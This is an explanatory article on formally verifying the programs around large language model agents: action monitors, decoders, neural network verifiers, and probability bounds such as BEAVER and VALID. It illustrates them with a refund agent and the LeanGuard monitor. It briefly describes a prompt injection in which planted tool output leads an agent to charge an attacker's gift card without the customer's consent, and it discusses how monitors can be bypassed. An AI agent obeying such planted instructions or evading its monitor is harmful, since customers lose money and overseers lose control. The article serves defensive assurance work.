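# Formally verified monitors, decoders, kernels and routers in the assurance of large AI models

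## The parts of a language-model system and what it means to verify one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a stated set. Engineers have applied it to cryptographic code, blockchain protocols and parts of operating systems. Nobody can yet verify a whole large language model, a neural network that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers. But a product built on such a model also contains ordinary programs, some of them small enough to prove correct. An action monitor checks each action the model proposes against written rules before the action takes effect. A constrained decoder restricts the text the model can produce. Kernels are the programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). Routers choose which model, or which part of a model, processes an input.

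### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), token i with score z_i gets the probability

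p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The last token becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Training can therefore greatly lower a bad token's score without ruling the token out. Some systems always take the most likely token instead of sampling, a method which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This removes the randomness,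 but the system will still pick a wrong token if that token has the top score.

A language model produces only text, so it needs other programs, called tools, to look things up or change something in the world, such as issuing a refund. A model connected to tools is called an agent. The developer describes each tool in a schema that lists its arguments and their types. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with the list of tools, and the model returns a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The application then runs the matching code, sends the result to the model, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls.

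The model only writes a request, and other code carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this division as a contract between application and model. The division lets a developer insert a monitor between the text that proposes a refund and the code that pays it, so the monitor can block the payment. But for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code, usually before the response reaches the application, so a monitor inside the application would usually act too late.

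### One refund request

The running example is a shop with an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a lamp from order 7314 arrived broken and asks for 40 dollars back.

A router picks a model, perhaps a small, cheap one for a routine request like this. Kernels compute that model's scores, token after token. When the model starts to write a tool call, the constrained decoder blocks every token that would make a valid call impossible to finish, so the result has an order number and an amount in the right fields. (OpenAI's "strict mode" is a feature of this kind, which makes calls follow the schema.) The action monitor then checks the finished call against the shop's rules and records, and admits or denies it. If the monitor admits the call, the payment tool transfers the money and the model writes the customer a reply.

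The shop has four rules:

1. A refund is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100.
2. The order belongs to the customer who is asking.
3. The customer has confirmed the refund.
4. Each order gets at most one refund.

A decoder could enforce the first rule, which concerns only the text of the call. The other three depend on facts that an output format can't establish, such as who placed order 7314. The monitor therefore needs its own access to those facts, and their source matters. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that applies very similar retail rules to tool-using agents. In the main example, an attacker plants an instruction in text that a tool returns, and the agent tries to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The monitor denies the call. It takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log, so a claim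 in the conversation that the customer has agreed has no effect.

Rules 3 and 4 are vaguer than they look. Does a confirmation of 40 dollars cover a refund of 90? If the payment system times out, has the order had its refund or not? Sankar and colleagues bind each confirmation to the exact action and its arguments, and let it serve only once. They also record a single-use action as spent before the tool runs, so that a lost reply cannot lead to a second payment. With the same two choices, the shop's rules become a single condition. For a customer u, an order o, an amount a and a log H of refunds already sent for payment:

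allow(u, o, a, H) ⇔ a is an integer, and 1 ≤ a ≤ 100, and owner(o) = u, and confirmed(u, o, a), and H contains no refund for o

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a monitor like this. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that intercepts the tool requests an agent sends through its gateway and evaluates them outside the agent's own code, including against rules about what happened earlier in the session.

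### What a proof establishes

The condition above is a specification, which is a precise statement of what a component must or must not do. A tester would run the monitor on some refunds and compare its answers with the specification. This can reveal mistakes, but only in the cases tested. Galois' *formal methods*, a guide from a company that verifies software, compares testing to measuring a few triangles to establish Pythagoras' theorem.

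A much smaller program than the monitor shows the difference. The function clamp takes an integer and returns 1 if it is below 1, 100 if it is above 100, and the integer itself otherwise. The specification is that for every integer x, 1 ≤ clamp(x) ≤ 100. Testing every 64-bit integer at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The proof covers every integer in three cases. If x is below 1, the result is 1. If x is above 100, the result is 100. Otherwise, x is already between 1 and 100, and the result is x. The result is in range in all three cases.

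A machine can find this proof unaided. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. It answers "sat" if such values exist and "unsat" if none do. To prove a claim with one, as Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, explain, the user asserts the claim's negation and hopes for "unsat". For clamp the whole input is:

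```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const x Int)
(define-fun clamp ((n Int)) Int
  (ite (< n 1) 1 (ite (> n 100) 100 n)))
(assert (or (< (clamp x) 1) (> (clamp x) 100)))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects the logic of integer arithmetic without products of unknowns, and "ite" means if-then-else. The assertion requires an integer whose clamped value falls outside the range. The solver returns "unsat", so no such integer exists. If the programmer had typed 1000 instead of 100 in the test n > 100, the solver would have returned "sat" and could have supplied a counterexample such as 101.

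Solvers work this smoothly only for certain kinds of question. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide every question of logical consequence. For harder claims, people use a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. A person, a search program or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the proof checker checks every step. A bad proof fails the check regardless of its source.

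A monitor is sound if every call it accepts satisfies the specification, and complete if it accepts every call that satisfies the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Meyer points out in *Soundness and completeness* that a bank can achieve it by declining every card transaction, and a refund monitor that denies everything is sound for the same reason. Sankar and colleagues prove that their monitor is both sound and complete, meaning that its decision procedure returns "true" exactly when the history of events satisfies the formal meaning of the policy.

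Neither property helps if the specification is wrong. For example, a function that always returns 50 also satisfies the specification for clamp. Adding a second clause, that clamp(x) = x whenever x is already in range, rules this function out. Even the correct clamp would be a poor choice for the refund agent, because it would turn a mistaken request for 5,000 dollars into a payment of 100 dollars, which the first rule allows. The shop would surely prefer a refusal, so the monitor denies such calls instead of adjusting them.

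AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language Cedar, contains a slip of this sort. Its example is a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule printed beneath it requires an amount below 500. A refund of exactly $500 is therefore refused, an error on the cautious side. A proof that the software applies Cedar rules faithfully would not expose the error, because the software does apply this rule faithfully. Similarly, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that in mathematics, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended.

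### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about a real program also relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything left unproved that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) traces the concept to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security.

The size of the trusted base depends on the claim. To believe a Lean theorem about clamp, one has to trust Lean's logic, the proof checker and the machine that runs it. To believe that the program on the shop's server behaves as the theorem states, one must also trust the compiler that translated it, as ammkrn explains in *Trust*, and the operating system and hardware it runs on.

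A program described as "verified" can have parts that no proof covers, and bugs tend to be in those parts, as a test from April 2026 shows. AI agents had written lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports testing it by fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with malformed input. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested a block of memory close to the largest possible 64-bit number, the runtime added 24 to the request, the sum wrapped around to a tiny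 number, and the program received far less memory than it had requested.

The proof checker can also fail, though this is rarer. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a security site, both Lean's own proof checker and an independent one accepted it. The release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe the flaw, now repaired, as one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. The flaw was unlikely to affect an honest proof about clamp. The risk is greater when an AI model writes the proofs and nobody reads them, and The Lean Language Reference advises treating such proofs as potentially malicious and running them through several independently written proof checkers.

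The refund agent's weakest points are probably more mundane than any of these. A proof about its monitor assumes that the order database correctly records who owns what, and that customers really agreed to what is recorded as confirmed. It also assumes complete mediation, the condition that every consequential action passes through the monitor. If a forgotten script can call the payment tool directly, the shop can lose money even though the theorem is true.

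Engineers set out such proofs and assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The refund agent's assurance case has to deal with a language model about which nothing has been proved. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests treating the model as an opaque component and supervising its output. The monitor's guarantee then holds whatever the model writes. But the agent could misstate the shop's returns policy, or pay 100 dollars for a lamp that was never broken, without violating any of the four rules. What can we conclude about a system from proofs about its parts when the largest part is unproved?

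## Why a small component can be proved correct and a whole model cannot

The shop would have little need for a monitor if somebody could prove that the model never proposes a wrong refund or sends a customer a harmful reply. Such a proof would need a precise definition of "harmful" and a way to trace every possible customer message through billions of multiplications. Neither exists for a model of commercial size, though researchers have proved narrower claims about smaller networks and put bounds on a few probabilities for large ones.

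### No formula for harm

The specification of clamp fits on one line. A specification of "harmless reply" would have to sort every possible text into allowed and forbidden, but whether a text is harmless often depends on facts outside it. "You can return the lamp within 60 days" is a good answer if the shop's return period is 60 days but misleading if it is 30.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, met this problem while trying to keep chatbots on topic. Their mathematics uses a set of forbidden replies, which they find hard to describe precisely and can't list, because the number of such replies grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of only 20 tokens.

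A developer can get around this with a proxy, for example by training a classifier to score texts for toxicity and defining "harmful" as a score above 0.5. That is a precise specification, but it inherits all the classifier's mistakes. Most researchers who verify neural networks have chosen another proxy, robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. If a network labels an image x0 as a cat, the specification is:

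for every image x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the score for "cat" is higher than the score for any other label

An image classifier can be proved robust without a formal definition of a cat, because the proof only has to show that tiny changes to an image don't change its label. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most of the field's work up to then concerned this kind of robustness for images. It is much less useful for a refund agent, because a customer can rewrite the whole message, and a proof about tiny changes to one message covers almost none of the messages the agent will receive.

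### Exact answers can take exponential time

Given a good specification, it is still hard to check exactly whether a network meets it, even for a simple type of network. Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is off when its input is negative and it outputs zero, and on when it passes its input along. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But a network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k on/off patterns.

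Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result cited in lattice-land's *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation*. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, such as scheduling and logic puzzles. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

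The link to logic puzzles is quite concrete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that encode puzzles of a type called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r". One can build the network as follows. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one ReLU. For this clause it is

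h = ReLU(r − p − q)

which equals 1 if the clause fails (r is true, p and q are false) and 0 in the other seven cases. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these h, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A network also accepts fractions such as 0.5 as inputs, which would be cheating. The second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. Now the question "can the first output be at least 1 while the second is at most 0?" has the same answer as the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

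NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but many actual networks are far easier. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off patterns. Three tools still settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. This was possible because many ReLUs are always on or always off within a limited range of inputs, and a tool that can show this needs to split only the remaining ones into cases. The tool needs bounds on the numbers inside the network to show which ReLUs are fixed.

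### Bounds that loosen with depth

The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7. A verifier can compute such intervals layer by layer through a network, with little more computation than running the network takes. The result is sound, since the true output always lies inside the computed interval, but the interval can be much too wide.

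A network that does nothing but rotate the plane shows how badly this can go. Each layer turns a point by 45 degrees:

(x, y) → ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

The inputs fill the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The first layer rotates this square by 45 degrees, so each coordinate of the true outputs can reach √2, about 1.41. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each coordinate, so it replaces the tilted square with the upright square around it, which has sides √2 times as long. Each later layer rotates the computed square and lengthens its sides by another factor of √2. After eight layers the true set is back where it started, but the computed sides are (√2)^8 = 16 times too long. After 80 layers they are (√2)^80 = 2^40, or about 10^12, times too long.

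Suppose the specification requires x to stay below 2.5. This is true at every depth, since x never exceeds √2. Interval arithmetic proves it for two layers, where its bound is 2. At the third layer the bound rises to about 2.83, and from there on the verifier has to return "unknown". The bounds are still correct at layer 80, but they are too loose to prove the requirement.

The error arises because intervals discard the relation between x and y. A better method keeps this relation by writing the starting point as x = a and y = b, where a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1. After one rotation, x = (a − b)/√2 and y = (a + b)/√2. After two, x = −b and y = a, and the bounds are exact. Researchers call a set described this way a zonotope, and it can be rotated any number of times without adding error.

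ReLU, however, has a bend at zero, and no linear expression in a and b can match it exactly. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope can enclose ReLU(z) by writing it as z/2 + 1/4 + c/4, where c is a new unknown between −1 and 1. This is sound, but it permits outputs as low as −1/2, although ReLU never returns a negative number. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds such an error and another unknown, and later layers can amplify the errors. In a deep network the bounds still become wide, though at a much later layer than with intervals.

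Language models are even harder to verify. They are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens of a text by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a method that doesn't track that the two factors are equal can conclude only that the product lies between −1 and 1. Tracking such relations takes a lot of computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which tries to extend findings about a network's inner workings from one input to all inputs close to it, tests its method on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Fully describing a single attention score would take 768², or about 590,000, terms, so the method computes bounds without writing them out. In the second of the model's 12 layers, with changes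 of at most 0.001, it certified 47.9% of the queries, while CROWN, a standard method that tracks linear bounds, certified 0.2%.

Memory is a further limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that the usual verification programs need all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. The paper uses techniques from large-model training to spread the work over several GPUs. This helps with larger models, but the bounds would be as loose as before.

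One could also change the model to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one selected mechanism inside a GPT-2-sized network with a short symbolic program and adjusts the rest of the network around it. It proves several properties of the mechanism, including that it matches the program's decisions. The proofs cover a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that they do not verify the original GPT-2.

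### The state of network verification in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between tools that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network.

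Thirteen tools took part in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2026. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track. It computes linear bounds on a GPU, and where these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It had also won in 2025, against six rivals, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points.

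The results for α,β-CROWN give an idea of what such tools can do:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN, image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
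| Vision transformers, image classification | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 was the largest network, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, but the questions about it were narrow. They covered only changes to particular images, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 pixel values. Some generators in the cGAN set are built from transformers, but they take only five numbers as input. The safeNLP networks classify sentences that a separate, unverified language model has already turned into 30 numbers.

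The networks in the transformer benchmark have two or three layers and classify small images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard operation with one that is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN still proved only 61.5% of the properties. The designers had removed images that a simple method could handle and images for which they found counterexamples, so this figure is not the success rate for a typical image. But these transformers are about 40,000 times smaller than a language model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

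The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Ladner and colleagues give it a perfect score, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because it contains almost no properties known to be false. ACT received ten penalties for wrong results elsewhere in the contest, so its perfect score needs confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty. A verifier is a complicated program and belongs to the trusted computing base of whatever it verifies. The organisers would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

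### What one can bound for a whole language model

All these tools analyse a network that maps an input to an output. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible reply, so one can ask how probable the bad replies are. BEAVER, a program by Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), addresses this question for a single prompt. The property it checks must be prefix-closed, meaning that once a text violates it, no continuation can fix it. For example, "The reply never contains another customer's email address" is prefix-closed, but "The reply ends with a greeting" isn't, because an unfinished reply may still get its greeting.

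BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and cuts off a branch as soon as it violates the property. Suppose that the model can begin its answer to the owner of the broken lamp in three ways: "Sure" with probability 0.6, "Sorry" with 0.3, or a stranger's email address with 0.1. BEAVER discards the last of these. So far, a good reply has a probability of at most 0.9, and of at least 0, since no reply is finished. BEAVER then extends "Sure". Suppose that after "Sure" the model stops with probability 0.5, goes on harmlessly with 0.3 and prints the address with 0.2. The finished reply "Sure" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The harmless continuation has 0.18, and another 0.12 is lost to the address. The new bounds are:

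lower bound = finished good replies = 0.30

upper bound = finished good replies + unfinished replies = 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.78

Two runs of the model are enough to prove that at least 22% of its replies to this prompt leak an address. Each further run can only tighten the bounds. BEAVER may drop unlikely branches to save memory, but it adds their probability to the upper bound as if they were all good, so the bounds stay sound.

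Suresh and colleagues ran BEAVER on 12 open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, allowing 100 runs of the model per prompt. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that at least 10% of the replies violate the property. For comparison they drew random replies and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives sound bounds. On six of the models, with ten times BEAVER's budget for the random sampling, the average shares of risky prompts were:

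| Property | Longest reply, in tokens | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked email address | 16 | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| No insecure code | 32 | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| No stereotypes | 48 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| No toxic text | 32 | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Sampling keeps drawing the same likely replies, and it finishes each one even if the first words already violate the property. This hardly matters for very short replies. The results for individual models also varied a lot. Qwen3-4B, for example, was risky on 63% of the privacy prompts and 43.6% of the coding prompts, but on none of the prompts about stereotypes or toxicity.

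A low count of risky prompts doesn't prove that a model is safe. On privacy, BEAVER found only 9% of prompts risky for Llama-3.2-3B, but it used almost its entire budget without reaching tight bounds, and Suresh and colleagues suspect that a longer search would find more. Longer replies make tight bounds harder to reach. If a model always gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9, the reply made of those tokens has a probability of about 0.6% at 48 tokens and less than one in a billion at 200, where a hundred runs would explore almost none of the possible replies. BEAVER also needs the model's full token probabilities, which a company that rents its model from another may not get. For toxicity, the specification is again a detector, applied to every prefix of the reply, so it might reject "I hate" before the sentence becomes "I hate to bother you".

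A bound for one prompt also does not apply to other prompts. Suresh and colleagues attached 50 randomly drawn adversarial openings to one privacy prompt, and BEAVER found Llama-3.2-3B risky for 29 of them. Standard statistics give 95% confidence that between 43% and 72% of all such openings are risky. This is a useful estimate but not a proof, and an attacker has no reason to draw openings from the same distribution.

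Emde and colleagues obtain a guarantee that holds for every prompt. Their method, VALID, uses a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain. The large model L drafts a reply y to a prompt x. VALID then compares L(y|x), the probability that the large model gave to this reply, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives to it without seeing the prompt. For a reply of N tokens, VALID accepts the draft only if

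L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where the developer chooses k. After T rejected drafts the system declines to answer. The probability that the finished system M gives the reply y then satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The proof is short. If y fails the test, the system never outputs it. If y passes, a single draft produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the probability over T drafts is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt x, so no jailbreak can raise it.

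With k = 3 and a single draft, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, the bound is (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^-22. For an on-topic reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 and so has no effect.

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues combined Llama-3-8B with a guide model of 184 million parameters. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA test. They then set k so that each off-topic reply in their test set had a probability of at most 10^-5, and counted a question as correct only if VALID also accepted the reference answer. The score fell to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^-10.

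These bounds apply to each reply separately. A hundred thousand differently worded off-topic replies, each with a probability of 10^-5, could together make up everything the system outputs. Adding up the bounds over all forbidden replies would limit their total probability, but nobody can list them all. The guide also doesn't see the prompt, so it can't detect when a reply that suits one question is wrong for another. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a fine answer from a tax chatbot asked about tax returns, but the chatbot might give the same answer to someone asking how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. For the refund agent, "We have refunded your 40 dollars" would look equally normal whether or not the shop had paid.

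The shop would need to cover all replies to all prompts, but BEAVER covers all replies to only one prompt, and VALID covers all prompts for only one reply. The shop would also need a definition of a bad reply.

### What makes a component provable

VALID's proof covers a loop of a few lines that compares two numbers. It doesn't depend on how Llama works, and it would hold for any model that reports its probabilities correctly. The refund monitor can be proved correct for the same reason, and its features correspond to the obstacles above.

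The monitor has an explicit specification, the condition allow(u, o, a, H). Once the records are fixed, a given call either satisfies this condition or does not, though people can still dispute whether its rules are the right ones.

With a million orders, each refunded or not, the shop's log can be in 2^1,000,000 states, far more than the number of ReLU patterns in an aircraft network. But the log has a simple structure, so the proof that no order gets two refunds takes only a few sentences. The log starts empty, so no order appears twice. Suppose no order appears twice before some call. If the monitor denies the call, the log stays the same. The monitor allows the call only if the log contains no refund for that order, so afterwards the log contains exactly one. Either way, no order appears twice after the call, and by induction this holds after any number of calls. Programmers call such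 a statement an invariant. Invariants are the main reason proofs about programs can cover unlimited inputs and running times. Nobody knows how to find similarly compact statements about the layers of a trained language model that would imply good behaviour.

The monitor's code is deterministic, so the same call with the same records always gets the same decision. For the invariant to hold, the monitor must also check the log and add the new entry in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two simultaneous refund requests for order 7314 could both find no refund in the log, and the shop would pay twice. Proofs can cover programs that run in parallel or make random choices, but they must account for every possible order of events and every random outcome.

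Finally, the monitor has a narrow interface. It receives only a customer, an order, an amount and a log, so the proof need not consider an eloquent paragraph about a ruined birthday, which fits into none of these fields. A language model has to accept any text, including that paragraph.

Small size makes a proof easier, but size alone is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The tools in VNN-COMP proved robustness claims about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on transformers with 76,000. Similarly, a short ordinary program can be very hard to analyse. A proof may well be feasible for a neural network with few inputs, a clear specification and simple operations.

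Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar view for cars, drones and robots that use large models. They argue against trying to prove such a model correct "in the abstract" and recommend choosing what they call tractable verification targets, which are parts whose correctness one can state explicitly and check independently. These include guardrails at interfaces, the code that translates a model's output into symbols, components for formal reasoning, and model-generated software. The researchers do not exclude neural networks, and cite a proof about an emergency braking system in which a trained controller acts on a mathematical model of the car.

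Their criteria put more weight on the specification than on the size or structure of the code. They also require that the property matter for the safety of the whole system. This is sensible because a property can be easy to prove but unimportant, like the one proved about clamp, which has little value to the shop.

### The falling price of proofs

Even for suitable components, proofs have taken a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose programmers proved that its code behaves as specified. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), this took 20 person-years. A shop is unlikely to fund that much work for a refund monitor.

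Some proofs about simpler programs take much less work. De Moura, the creator of Lean, reports that proving the soundness of Cedar's policy validator took 18 person-days. AI models have since taken over much of the routine work. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial programs on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas.

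By late 2026, AI was writing proofs on a scale that no human team had attempted. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October that Claude had produced machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. The proofs concern security properties, which are weaker than full correctness. For one library for RISC-V processors, the theorem rules out crashes from memory errors for every input up to a fixed size, but only in single-threaded test programs that use the library. A function could still return the wrong answer without violating the theorem. AI models have also begun to write proofs about GPU code.

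Google DeepMind went further and proved that the cryptographic code in libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, does what its specifications require when compiled for Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the method, AlphaProof Code, in which people direct a large group of AI agents. The agents first defined in Lean what each Arm instruction does and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. They then wrote specifications of the library's cryptography, with 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect these to the finished program, instruction by instruction.

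Because the proof concerns the compiled program, it doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct, unlike the proof about clamp. It does assume that the definitions of the processor and of Linux are correct. The theorem also covers only the library. As Tom's Hardware points out, a proof of this sort would probably not catch code added to the app that copied messages before they were encrypted.

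No one needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof as long as the proof checker is sound, but people do have to read the specifications. DeepMind's researchers report that most of their effort went into the specifications, and conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The refund monitor is also likely to be harder to specify than to prove correct. An AI model could probably complete the proof in an afternoon, but the shop would still have to decide on its rules.

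## Monitors that check each action against written rules

Once the shop has decided on its rules, a program has to apply them to every call the agent makes. In 1972 James Anderson described such a program, the reference monitor, in a planning study for the US Air Force. It stands between untrusted software and everything that software could use or damage. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely.

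Complete mediation, meaning that no action bypasses the monitor, depends mostly on how engineers connect the system. AWS's gateway for agents blocks all tool calls that no policy allows, but AWS states that this applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. The monitor must also resist tampering, so the refund rules cannot be kept only in the model's prompt, which the model can ignore or be talked out of following. The size condition is easier to meet. The three customer-service policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote for their monitor, LeanGuard, cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean.

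### How LeanGuard reaches a decision

The agent proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes rules, proofs or approval records. Code called the adapter then takes a snapshot of the shop's database, checks the call's arguments and derives the facts that the rules need, such as who owns order 7314. The monitor applies the rules using only the call, these facts and its own log.

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. A permit puts an action in an authorised class, and the monitor denies any action for which no permit holds. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. A forbid blocks an action even if a permit holds and every requirement is met; in one experiment, forbids covered operations such as erasing audit logs. Because a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement or a forbid, the shop can add a strict rule without rereading all its broad permits.

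Rules about the past use three operators:

- PREVIOUS p: p held at the event just before this one.
- ONCE p: p held at some earlier event.
- p SINCE q: q held at some earlier event, and p has held at every event after it.

Each operator can have a time window, such as the last ten minutes, and a scope. If the scope is order 7314, "the previous event" means the previous event concerning that order, even if the agent has since acted for another customer.

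In this form, the shop's policy consists of one permit and four requirements:

```
permit         the tool is "refund"
requirement 1  amount is an integer, and 1 ≤ amount ≤ 100
requirement 2  owner(order) = customer
requirement 3  (not ended(customer, order, amount))
                 SINCE confirmed(customer, order, amount)
requirement 4  not ONCE refund_sent(order)
```

The event "ended" occurs when the customer withdraws a confirmation or a refund uses it up. The monitor logs the event "refund_sent" just before it passes a refund to the payment tool.

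Requirement 4 contains a trap. Suppose the monitor can't read part of its log. If it treated this failure as "no refund found", the word "not" would turn the failure into a reason to pay. LeanGuard therefore treats an error as different from "false" and denies any call for which a relevant check ends in an error. Let P, R and F be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, and c the call together with its facts and log. The decision is then:

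allow ⇔ (some p in P holds for c) and (every r in R holds for c) and (no f in F holds for c) and (no check on c ends in an error)

At 10:02 the owner of the broken lamp presses a button to confirm a $40 refund. At 10:03 the agent calls the refund tool, the monitor allows the call and logs it, and the payment system does not respond. The agent repeats the call at 10:04.

| Check | Call at 10:03 | Repeat at 10:04 |
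|---|---|---|
| Permit for the refund tool | holds | holds |
| 1. Amount from 1 to 100 | holds | holds |
| 2. Customer owns the order | holds | holds |
| 3. Confirmation still open | holds, confirmed at 10:02 | fails, used at 10:03 |
| 4. No earlier refund | holds | fails, sent at 10:03 |
| Errors | none | none |
| Decision | allow | deny |

The denial protects the shop from paying twice. If the payment really did fail, though, the customer gets nothing until somebody looks into it.

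### What the theorem covers

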